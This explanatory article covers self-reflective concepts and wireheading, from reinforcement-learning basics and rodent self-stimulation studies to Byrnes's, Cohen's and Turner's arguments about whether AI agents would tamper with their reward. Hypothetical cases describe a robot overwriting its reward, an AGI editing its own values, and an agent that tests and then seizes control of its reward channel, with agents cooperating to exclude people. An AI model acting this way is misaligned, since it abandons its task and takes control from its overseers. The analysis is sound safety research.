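# Self-reflective concepts and the capacity to modify one's own internal settings, in humans and artificial agents

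## Reward, learned value and world-models

A self-reflective concept represents something inside the mind that holds it. People have many, such as "my mood", "my craving for a cigarette" and "the way I learn best". An artificial agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, could form such concepts too, for instance of the score its designers use to train it. Once an agent can think about a feature of itself, it can make plans about that feature, including plans to change it directly. For example, a tired student drinks coffee to become alert, and a program with access to its own files might rewrite the number that records how well it is doing.

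The subject draws on machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of desire. It matters for AI safety because designers shape an agent's behaviour through quantities that a capable agent might learn to alter. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses it in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a machine that could do whatever human intelligence can do, using principles similar to the brain's. Whether such a machine, or a person, would want to alter itself depends on how it comes to want anything, which Byrnes explains starting from reinforcement learning.

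### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do from a reward signal, a number that measures how well things are going right now. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that produces this number. When someone bites into a slice of cake, inborn circuits respond to the sugar and fat. These circuits, which make sweet food count as good when the body needs energy, act as the reward function, and their momentary response acts as the reward signal. In a cleaning robot, the reward function may be a few lines of code that give, for example, +1 for each piece of litter the robot drops into its bin, −3 if its battery runs flat away from the charger, and 0 at all other moments.

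Momentary reward is a poor guide to action. Queuing at the bakery gives the cake eater no reward, and driving back to the charger gives the robot none, yet both actions are sensible because they tend to lead to reward later. The agent therefore learns a value function, an estimate of how good a situation or plan is, and uses it to choose actions. Many agents also learn a world-model, a representation of how things work that they use to predict what will happen. For example, the cake eater knows that the bakery shuts at six, and the robot has learned that the kitchen floor is dirty after dinner and that carpet drains its battery faster than tile.

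Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the value of a situation as the reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is the average of G over possible outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

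An agent does not start out knowing these values and has to estimate them from experience. The basic learning rule is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The learning rate sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose someone has never eaten a certain cake and has no expectations of it, so its estimated value starts at 0. Each slice yields a reward of 10, and the learning rate is 0.5.

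| Slice | Old value | Reward | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate climbs towards 10 in smaller and smaller steps, because the agent learns little from a reward it already expects. A smaller reward than expected lowers the estimate. If a fourth slice were stale and yielded only 2, the error would be −6.75 and the estimate would fall to about 5.4.

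A small change lets the rule handle delayed rewards. The agent replaces the reward in the rule with the reward plus the discounted value of the situation it reaches next. Queueing at the bakery yields a reward of 0, but it leads to eating a slice, which the agent values at 8.75 after three good ones. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the same learning rate, one visit raises the value of queueing from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.75), or about 3.9. In this way, value spreads backwards from the bite to the queue, and then to the walk into town.

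The rule describes a program exactly, since a programmer wrote it, but it is less secure as an account of people. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who learned from reward which response to make. A fast process based on working memory and a slower, habit-like process together explained their choices best, and neither worked like standard reinforcement learning. The result covers one kind of laboratory task, but it is a reason to read the cake table as a simplification.

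Researchers usually treat the reward function as part of the agent's environment, even in an animal, where the mechanism sits inside the body. They do this because the reward function defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy's overview uses both placements. One diagram shows an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal, while in the definition of a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model of a task, the environment sends the reward. The choice matters little for a program that plays backgammon but a good deal for an agent that can change its own reward function, because the usual convention excludes such an agent by definition.

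### Habit and planning

In model-free learning, an agent stores a value for each action based on past rewards and repeats the actions that were rewarded. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the agent avoids working out consequences but chooses badly when circumstances or goals change, because its stored values are out of date. For example, if a bakery moves across town, a purely model-free customer keeps walking to the old location until enough failed trips have lowered the stored value of going there.

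In model-based planning, an agent uses its world-model to predict the result of each plan it considers, scores those results, and then picks a plan. A customer who plans this way can go to the bakery's new address as soon as she hears that it has moved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, names Dyna, a 1991 program, as an influential early design, and reports that agents built on language models now use world-models successfully too.

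Psychologists find both patterns in animals and people. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) traces them to two old ideas, the law of effect (animals repeat what brought reward) and the cognitive map. According to *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026), most researchers accept that two systems underlie the two patterns. That paper is part of a line of research that looks for one system behind both.

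A planner must score the futures it imagines, but it usually cannot use the reward function to do so. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes includes this limit in his definition of a model-based agent. The agent cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical cases and can learn about it only by observing the rewards it actually gives. Taste circuits, for example, respond to sugar on the tongue, and imagining sugar does not put it there. The planner therefore relies on its learned value function and, in many designs, a learned reward model that predicts the reward at each step.

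The cleaning robot shows what difference this makes. Its battery is half empty, and it compares two plans. If it cleans the kitchen and then recharges, its world-model predicts eight pieces of litter and a safe return. If it also cleans the hallway, the model predicts ten pieces and an 80 per cent chance of a flat battery. A robot that has learned from experience that a flat battery carries a penalty of 3 scores the longer plan at 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 7.6, ignoring discounting, and chooses the shorter one, which scores 8. A robot whose battery has never run flat, and which has not yet learned any penalty for it, scores the longer plan at 10 and chooses that. The penalty is in its code, but that part of the code runs only when the battery goes flat.

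A chess program is one exception, because its code contains the rule for checkmate and it can apply that rule to positions it has only simulated. In the open world, the rewards that designers care about most, such as a person's approval after the fact, can rarely be written as such a rule.

Byrnes describes the resulting agent as a planner that acts on its present desires, combined with a simple process that edits those desires whenever the reward signal differs from what the planner expected. The combined system tends towards reward over time, though the planner pursues whatever it values at the moment, which may be something else. In this model-based design, programmers build in the planning from the start. He contrasts this with large model-free networks, where planning may or may not emerge during training and, if it does, its goal may or may not match the reward function.

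### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes thinks that, roughly, the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. He also thinks all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function.

The third post of Byrnes's series, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch. More than 90 per cent of the brain's volume does, including the cortex. These regions produce useless output early in life and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuitry that the genome specifies, and its jobs include training the regions that learn. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a squirrel and a person may have broadly similar learning machinery but end up with different aims, because the squirrel's innate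 circuitry rewards burying nuts in autumn and the person's rewards, say, social status.

In this picture, the learning part generates a thought, such as "I'll go out and get some cake". A thought can be a plan, a memory, a perception or anything else the world-model is representing at that moment. A large set of learned assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, then predicts how the thought will turn out. One predicts a sweet taste, another predicts tears, and another predicts how good the thought will prove overall, which makes it the nearest thing in the brain to a value function. The innate part combines these predictions with its own information about the body, such as hunger or nausea, and accepts or rejects the thought. If accepted, the thought stays, gains strength and can start to move muscles; otherwise, another thought replaces it. What happens afterwards produces signals that correct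 the assessors, so a stale slice of cake would lower the value they predict for cake.

The assessors are needed because the two parts represent information differently. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to a prediction of sweetness, but they cannot contain a rule about bakeries, because each brain learns that concept for itself and the neurons that will store it are not fixed in advance.

This arrangement blurs the textbook distinction between reward and value. In Byrnes's example, a learned assessor predicts that eating a cracker will provide salt, the innate part detects that the body is short of salt, and the idea of eating the cracker produces a positive signal. The innate part can therefore respond to a plan before it is carried out. But because it responds to the assessors' predictions, it has little information about an experience they have learned nothing about.

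This hypothesis is contested. Byrnes offers it as his own view and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists researchers who would probably agree with him about learning from scratch, including the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly. Those who would probably disagree include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science, who hold that evolution equips the cortex with specialised abilities from the start. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls his work a remarkable synthesis, though its author had been thinking along similar lines since 2016. The hypothesis also resembles the old "triune brain" theory, in which a lizard brain sits beneath a rational one, but Byrnes rejects that theory outright. In his version,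 both parts are ancient and each needs the other.

Much of the argument about self-reflective concepts holds even if he is wrong about the anatomy. It assumes an agent that scores its plans with something it has learned, and a separate process that corrects the scores. Engineers can build such an agent regardless of how the cortex works.

### Internal settings and wireheading

Internal settings are the quantities inside an agent that shape how it feels, learns or chooses. In a brain, they include the strengths of the connections between neurons and the levels of the chemicals that govern alertness and mood. In the cleaning robot, they are the reward function, the learned values, the learning rate and the discount factor. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its internal settings include its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations,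 which are temporary numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Developers often also train language models with reinforcement learning, but the reward function is then usually part of the training software rather than the model.

Settings change all the time without anyone intending it. Byrnes compares the brain's plasticity to the variables of an ordinary program, such as a player's health in a video game, which go up and down as the program runs. A meal reduces hunger, and each slice of cake in the table changed a learned value. The student with the coffee, by contrast, has an idea of her own alertness and acts to raise it. People mostly have to change their settings indirectly, as she does, whereas a program with permission to edit its own files could write in the new number.

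Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. A cleaning robot would be wireheading if it left litter on the floor and overwrote its reward with the largest number its memory could hold.

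## What a self-reflective concept is and how an agent comes to want what it names

A robot that overwrites its own reward has either done so by accident or planned it, and to plan it the robot needs some idea that the reward exists. That idea would be a self-reflective concept, which is a concept in an agent's world-model that stands for something inside the agent. The agent must be able to use the concept to predict and plan, just as someone who wants cake uses the concept of a bakery. For example, a smoker who expects his craving to peak after dinner, and arranges to be at the cinema then, is using a concept of his own craving.

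An agent can have an internal state without having a concept of it. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that scores every position it considers. Antikythera's *Other Minds* points out that the program models only the board and the possible paths through the game, with no sense of a self that acts. The scores guide its play, but its model of the game doesn't represent them, so it can only look for ways to raise them by finding better moves.

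The definition also does not depend on consciousness. A program that records "my reward is 7" and plans around that fact has a self-reflective concept, whether or not it feels anything. An animal may feel pain without having a concept of pain that it can use in a plan. Recognising oneself in a mirror is a separate ability. A chimpanzee that sees a paint mark in a mirror and touches its own forehead shows that it recognises its body, but it may have no concept of its moods. A program with no body could fail every mirror test and still hold an exact description of its learning rate.

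In the discussion of *Intuitive self models 2 conscious awareness*, Byrnes distinguishes thoughts about the world from thoughts about thoughts. "The apple is in the cupboard" is about the world, while "the apple is on my mind" is about which concepts are active in the brain. If Ann bought the apple, then the fruit Ann bought is in the cupboard, but someone can have the apple on her mind without thinking of it as the fruit Ann bought. A thought about thoughts therefore depends on how the thinker represents a thing as well as on the thing itself.

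Self-reflective concepts differ in how far they reach into the machinery of motivation.

| What the concept stands for | Example of a thought that uses it | A plan it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling good | "I'm happier after a run" | Go for a run to lift one's mood |
| The reward signal | "Sweets set off certain signals in my brain" | Set off the signals with a drug or an electrode |
| One's desires | "I crave a cigarette after dinner" | Take a medicine that dulls the craving |
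| The process that edits desires | "Every cigarette strengthens the craving" | Refuse the first cigarette |

Almost everyone has a concept of feeling good, but forming a concept of the reward signal takes some theory. Byrnes suspects that felt pleasure has a complicated relationship with the signal that trains the brain, so the two concepts may not match. Not every agent acquires these concepts in the order of the rows. A teenager can know his cravings well without having heard of a reward signal.

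The last row matters most for an agent's long-term behaviour. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures this process as a simple-minded demon inside the agent's head that edits its desires after each surprising reward. An agent that learns about the demon can form desires about it. It might want to help the demon, sabotage it, or get more of the reward that the demon responds to.

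### From a concept to a motive

Byrnes's case that such an agent could want to change itself rests on four premises.

1. An agent can plan only for what it has a concept of.
2. Its world-model can come to include its own internals.
3. Credit assignment, the learning process that decides which concepts gain or lose value after a reward or a disappointment, can attach value to a concept of those internals.
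4. The agent has some way to act on the setting that the concept stands for.

If all four premises hold, the agent can have a motive to change its own settings. The argument does not establish how strong that motive will be, which depends mainly on the third premise.

Byrnes defends the first premise with the example of football. People can like football because "football" is a concept in their world-models, but they can't like a pattern of sights and sounds that they have never conceived of. They might enjoy the pattern if they came across it, but until then they won't plan to bring it about. Byrnes rejects the objection that they must, in some sense, like it already, because hardly anyone would claim to have liked a boyfriend a year before learning that he existed.

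### Stumbled-on and planned tampering

Animals that stimulate their own brains look like a counterexample. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues made certain neurons in mice sensitive to laser light and gave the mice a lever that switched the laser on. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger whose bursts resemble the reward prediction error. The mice readily learned to press the lever without earlier training or food as a reward. Animals pressing a lever for food press less once they are full, but the mice pressing for the laser did not slow down in this way. Presumably none of them had a concept of dopamine or of reward.

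The premise still holds because it is about planning, and a mouse can discover the lever without a plan. In stumbled-on tampering, an agent happens to do something that raises its reward signal, learns to value that action more, and repeats it. In planned tampering, the only kind that requires a self-reflective concept, an agent predicts that an action it has never tried would change an internal setting, and takes the action for that reason.

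Stumbled-on and planned tampering call for different precautions. A designer can prevent the first by denying the agent access to its own settings while it is learning. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum discussion, Byrnes predicts that a "baby" AGI with easy access to its reward channel would try it immediately and then do nothing else. He is much less sure about an "adult" AGI that gets access, along with an explanation, after it has learned to care about other things. But an agent can plan to tamper without ever having tried it, so one that has never tampered may not have thought of it yet, or may not have had the chance.

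An agent can also come to plan for something it first found by accident. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested whether rats that work for stimulation have a specific outcome in mind, in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*. They taught each rat that one sound meant a sugar pellet and another meant one second of dopamine stimulation. The rat then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the final test, the researchers played the sounds while neither lever delivered anything. If a rat thinks of the particular outcome when it hears a sound, it should press the matching lever.

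The answer depended on the frequency of the stimulation. Six rats received 20 pulses a second, close to the brain's natural prediction error signal. They pressed the lever when every press delivered stimulation, but largely gave up when it took an average of five and then ten presses, although they kept working for pellets. When they heard the sound that signalled stimulation, they didn't favor either lever. Five other rats received 50 pulses a second, which is faster than these neurons naturally fire during learning. They kept pressing as the number of presses required rose, and they went to the matching lever about as reliably after the stimulation sound as after the pellet sound. The groups were small, though the team repeated the 20-pulse result in new animals.

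*Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* supports the same conclusion. Mice poked their noses into a port to stimulate neurons in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. They responded to changes in how much effort the stimulation required and in whether poking still produced it, both hallmarks of goal-directed behaviour. So a rodent pressing a lever is not always acting out of habit. But these animals were pursuing something they had already experienced. They needed a concept of an event, something like "the jolt from the left lever", and they could have it without knowing that the jolt acted on their own learning.

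### How a world-model comes to include its owner

In *Intuitive Self-Models*, Byrnes supports the second premise. He argues that the brain learns by predicting incoming data, and builds models of whatever helps it predict. These include models of trucks, shoes and birds, but also of the brain's own workings. For example, the cortex cannot support reading an insurance form and pondering the meaning of life at the same time. He suggests that what people know as "awareness" is a model of this limit, a sort of space in which only one thing can be present at a time.

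A learning system may not form such a model. Byrnes grants that it can miss a pattern even when the pattern would improve its predictions, and some tasks contain no such pattern. AlphaGo needs no concept of itself because nothing inside the program changes what the rules of Go allow. A self-model would be more useful to a cleaning robot. If the robot tends to misjudge distances in dim light, a model that includes this tendency will better predict its collisions in the evening.

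Designers could try to prevent an agent from forming a concept of reward by withholding the reward signal from the data that its world-model receives. A capable agent in the open world could still form the concept, for example by inspecting its own memory, or by reading a textbook on reinforcement learning and working out that it probably has a reward function. People seem to have no such barrier, since they are well aware of feeling good.

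### Which concept gets the credit

A concept of reward does not motivate an agent until it acquires value, which in Byrnes's account happens through a simple, automatic process. As a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the agent gets an unexpected reward is credited for it and gains value. Someone who wins a prize may come to value hard work or his lucky underwear, depending on which he was thinking about when he heard the news, and he does not choose which.

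Experiments on movement give this rule some support. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* measured dopamine in mice that were roaming freely, with no task or reward. Over the following minutes, the mice more often made the brief movements that had coincided with higher dopamine. Artificially triggering dopamine had a similar effect. These results don't establish whether the rule also applies to abstract thoughts.

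Timing complicates the rule. Byrnes imagines being punched in the back while walking down the street and thinking about last night's television. If the television show got the credit, he would brace for back pain whenever he thought of it. He believes the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the blow before it updates its predictions. The reward signal must also come quickly. According to *Reinforcement, Dopamine and Rodent Models in Drug Development for ADHD*, a pulse of dopamine strengthens connections between the cortex and the striatum, but not if it is delayed. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come just before the surprise, a thought about the reward signal itself usually comes too late to get credit.

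Built-in biases, which Byrnes calls priors, also restrict what can get the credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they do not easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. A bias can also lengthen the delay over which learning works. Nausea creates an aversion to foods eaten a few hours earlier, apparently because neurons that respond to taste stay in a specially marked state for hours. Byrnes tentatively suggests that the brain may also favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas when both predict a reward. If so, the taste of a sweet would be more likely to get the credit than the concept of a reward signal.

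### Finders keepers

The easiest factor to calculate is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Once a concept predicts a reward well, the prediction error shrinks, so later concepts get little credit for the reward. Psychologists call this blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to experiments by Leon Kamin, who trained rats thoroughly on one cue and found that they then learned nothing about a second cue presented alongside it. The second cue came just before the outcome every time, so closeness in time could not be enough for learning.

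The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a small change to the learning rule for the cake. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes it, they calculated a single prediction error from all the cues present, where earlier theory had calculated one for each cue:

change in a cue's value = learning rate × (reward − total value of all cues present)

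Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns early that eating candy is rewarding, and much later that "certain neural signals in my brain" predict the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the values the child assigns to eating candy and to the neural signals both start at 0.

| Trial | Cues present | Reward expected | Prediction error | Value of "candy" afterwards | Value of "the signal in my brain" afterwards |
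|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Candy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Candy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | Candy | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 5 | Candy and signal | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

After the fifth trial the two values add up to 1, the error is zero, and learning stops. The value of the signal concept stays at 0.03 no matter how much more candy the child eats. If both concepts had been present from the start, the first error of 1 would have raised each value to 0.5, about sixteen times as high. An agent that learns about its reward signal after it has learned to value ordinary things should therefore care about the signal much less than one that knew of it from the start.

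This protection fails when the reward changes. Dudhabhate and Costa report that a larger, smaller or different reward lets animals learn about the second cue. Suppose the person in the table now triggers the signal directly, with both concepts still in mind, and receives a reward of 10. The expected reward was 1, so the error is 9 and each concept gains 4.5, which means a single episode of wireheading could undo years of blocking.

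Artificial stimulation does prevent blocking in the laboratory. Millard and colleagues trained nine rats to expect food after a light, then added a sound. Normally the rats would have learned little about the sound, because the light already predicted the food. But the team stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived, and the rats learned that the sound meant food. The team used 20 pulses a second, the rate that the other rats had soon stopped working for. A signal can therefore change what an animal learns even if the animal doesn't much want the signal. Byrnes's argument depends on this difference between the reward signal and the desire for it.

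Blocking is in dispute. A team led by Maes reported 15 failed attempts to replicate it, which Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes to features of their method, such as how noticeable the cues were. Separate evidence supports the idea that cues add up. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla trained animals on two cues separately and then rewarded them for the pair. Responses to each cue fell, as the equation predicts, because the animals expected more from the pair than they received. The equation still has known gaps. For example, it does not explain why animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met without reward. The table is a guide to the direction of the effect, since its exact figures depend on the chosen learning rate.

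### Knowing without craving

Byrnes tests the account on himself. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. His explanation is that credit assignment responds strongly to direct experience and hardly at all to hearsay or papers about how cocaine binds to dopamine transporters. This is why people become addicted after using cocaine but not after reading about it.

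Knowledge can also motivate without first-hand experience. A video game player who has never lost to a particular enemy still avoids it because he wants to win and can predict what would happen. Similarly, someone considering a drug for the first time may think "I am going to feel really good", a thought that already has some value from past occasions. Byrnes accepts this in *AGI and Wireheading* but considers the pull weaker and more indirect, and concern for one's family can outweigh it. After the first use, the specific thought of taking the drug gains great value of its own and keeps coming back.

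So the reward concept can lead an agent to plan tampering even if it has never tampered before. Whether it does depends on how much value the agent attaches to the concept compared with everything else it cares about. Reward might be one aim among many, or it might override the rest. The cocaine example rests only on Byrnes's introspection, and his knowledge of the drug's harms may explain part of his reaction.

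Blocking may also fail to limit learning about drugs. *Disordered gambling* describes a model by the neuroscientist David Redish in which a drug acts directly on the dopamine system and so produces a prediction error every time, however much the user expects the drug. Learning in the table stopped once the error shrank to zero, but in Redish's model the error persists and the value of everything associated with the drug keeps rising. Recordings from animals that give themselves cocaine fit the model, but results in humans have been more mixed.

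### Reaching the setting

The fourth premise is that the agent has some way to act on itself. People mostly do this indirectly. Byrnes once felt tears coming as his boss yelled at him, though he very much wanted not to cry. But he can produce a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks credit assignment works the same way. People cannot simply decide that a concept will gain value, but someone who hates a task and wants to like it may be able to change how they feel by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

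He has a reason to expect that direct control is missing. The part of the brain that proposes plans and the part that assesses them learn from different signals and often conflict. If the planner could set the assessments of its own plans, it could get any plan approved, and the assessments would be useless as a check.

Brain-imaging studies have tested how well the roundabout method works. In *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, people lay in a scanner and tried to raise activity in the region that contains their dopamine neurons by imagining food, friends, achievements or romance. A smiley on a screen rose and fell with the activity after a delay of about five seconds. *Co-Boost* reports that regular cocaine users can learn to do this about as well as other people, and that those who did it better craved the drug less. However,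 the skill did not carry over after a single session, and the link with craving is only a correlation. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* suggests that believing one has succeeded may be enough to lift one's mood, so feeling better does not prove control.

More direct tools are appearing. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, researchers aimed ultrasound through the skull at a region that processes reward, and people became more sensitive to reward. This is still much less precise than choosing how much one particular concept should be worth.

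Byrnes points out that an AGI might hack into its learned values and set them however it liked. The agent would judge this plan like any other, so it would make the edit only if something it already valued favoured doing so. But once it could write to its own value function, it would no longer need a surprising reward to start wanting something new, and neither timing nor blocking would limit what it came to want.

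## Wanting one's own reward, as one aim among many or above everything

An agent that can alter its own reward may want to do so to varying degrees. Byrnes says an agent has a weak wireheading drive if it wants a higher reward signal, other things equal, and a strong wireheading drive if it wants this above everything else. A cleaning robot with the weak drive might overwrite its reward when it had nothing to clean, but not while the kitchen needed sweeping. A robot with the strong drive would overwrite its reward even then, and would stop sweeping permanently if it could.

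Byrnes has described the strong drive in two ways. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an agent with this drive sees reward as "the sum total of everything that I care about in the universe". In his later series, the agent wants a higher signal and "would do anything to get it". A robot that likes clean floors but would always sacrifice them for reward fits only the later description, because it cares about something besides reward.

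This matters because Byrnes claims in the series that avoiding the strong drive is trivial and automatic, as long as credit assignment has at least once given value to something other than reward or feeling good. The claim is true under the 2021 wording, because an agent that values anything else does not care about reward alone. It does not follow under the later wording. If credit assignment leaves a robot valuing its reward at 1,000 and a clean floor at 1, the robot values something besides reward but will still give up the clean floor whenever the two conflict.

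Whether an agent would alter its own reward depends on the size of the possible increase as well as the strength of its desire for reward. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about suffering, describes a parent who gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and each child's a weight of 0.5. Suppose her happiness is 6 and each of her two children's is 8, for a total of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. A machine could raise her happiness to 10, but her children would be neglected and fall to 3 each. The total would drop to 13, so she would refuse. If the machine could raise her happiness to 12, the total would be 15 and she would accept. A person's happiness can presumably rise only so far, but a program can set its reward to any number its memory can hold. An agent that scored plans in proportion to the reward they bring could therefore have a weak drive for reward in everyday life and still abandon all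 its other aims for one large edit to its reward. On Byrnes's account the result could be different, because the value of the thought "I will raise my reward" comes from credit assignment and need not grow with the size of the reward.

The weak drive is much harder to avoid. Once an agent has a concept of its reward signal, credit assignment can attach value to that concept on many occasions. Blocking, timing and built-in biases can keep the value small, but Byrnes doubts they can keep it at zero. He vaguely imagines that designers would have to do that by finding the concept in the world-model and disconnecting it by hand.

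He also briefly mentions that an agent with the weak drive might turn itself into one with the strong drive. It is hard to see why it would do so on purpose. An agent that cares about clean floors can foresee that they will stay dirty once it cares only about reward. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in Byrnes's series, last revised in January 2026, lists keeping one's goals unchanged among the aims that agents with very different goals would share. The change would appeal only to an agent whose drive for reward already outweighed the loss of everything else it cared about, and that drive would not really be weak.

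An accidental change seems more plausible. An agent that tampers once for a small gain may then want to do it much more, as a person might after trying cocaine. An agent that understands how it learns therefore has a reason not to tamper even once, but one that underestimates how much a single episode will change its values could end up with a strong drive it never wanted.

### An explanation that no reward can refute

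Byrnes's reassurance depends on which thoughts happen to get the credit for reward, whereas a rival argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) depends on what a capable learner would conclude about where reward comes from. The paper considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. When designers send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. The paper adds that "no observation can refute that".

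Michael Cohen explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by supposing that reward equals the number on the box (the box hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis). If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well.

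The agent can test the box and camera hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. A reward of 1 refutes the box hypothesis. A test of the wire behind the camera might also refute the camera hypothesis, but only in favour of a cause even closer to the agent's memory. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera or the wire, regardless of how good the world is.

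Whether the test is worth running depends on the odds and on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and 1 per step from controlling the camera, and cares about the next million steps. The expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 units of reward, and the test takes a few steps at most. Cohen contrasts this kind of case with one where the rival hypothesis is a billion times less likely and only the next five rewards matter. The expected gain would then be about two billionths of a unit of reward, and a rational agent would not run the test.

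Cohen's full argument, which ends with the agent seizing control of its reward, has six assumptions. Some designs or situations would break them.

| Assumption | A case where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A program for one narrow task, which can do well without reasoning about its goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | A pessimistic agent that expects any untried plan to go badly |
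| It does not find the box hypothesis vastly more plausible from the start | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth |
| Testing is cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions are varied enough to let it seize control | An agent in a sealed room with its operator, which cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens |
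| A more capable agent will beat less capable opponents | A contest between agents of similar ability, although Cohen expects them to cooperate and leave people out |

One interviewer suggests training the agent with the paper in place and telling it that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the message must also reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, so enough such training might make the agent dismiss it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether it would.

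In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that rewards are ambiguous. A history of penalties for lying fits both "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad", and any history of rewards fits liking the reward signal for its own sake. Cohen's agent chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, so discovering the source of its reward changes its behaviour. Byrnes's agent instead chooses by its learned values, so it can know that tampering would bring a great deal of reward without caring much.

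### Does training on reward produce a desire for reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

In his main example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its routines for recognising and fetching rubbish. Later, the robot learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that cared about the button would leave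 rubbish on the floor.

Other researchers expect training to produce reward optimisers because it selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. The discussion in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* adds that a training update depends on the computations the agent actually ran, so an agent that never chooses to tamper gets no direct push towards tampering, however much reward it would have received.

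Theorems also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the most rewarding behaviour. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world. An agent that met them would cross the globe to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. But such learning requires the agent to try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

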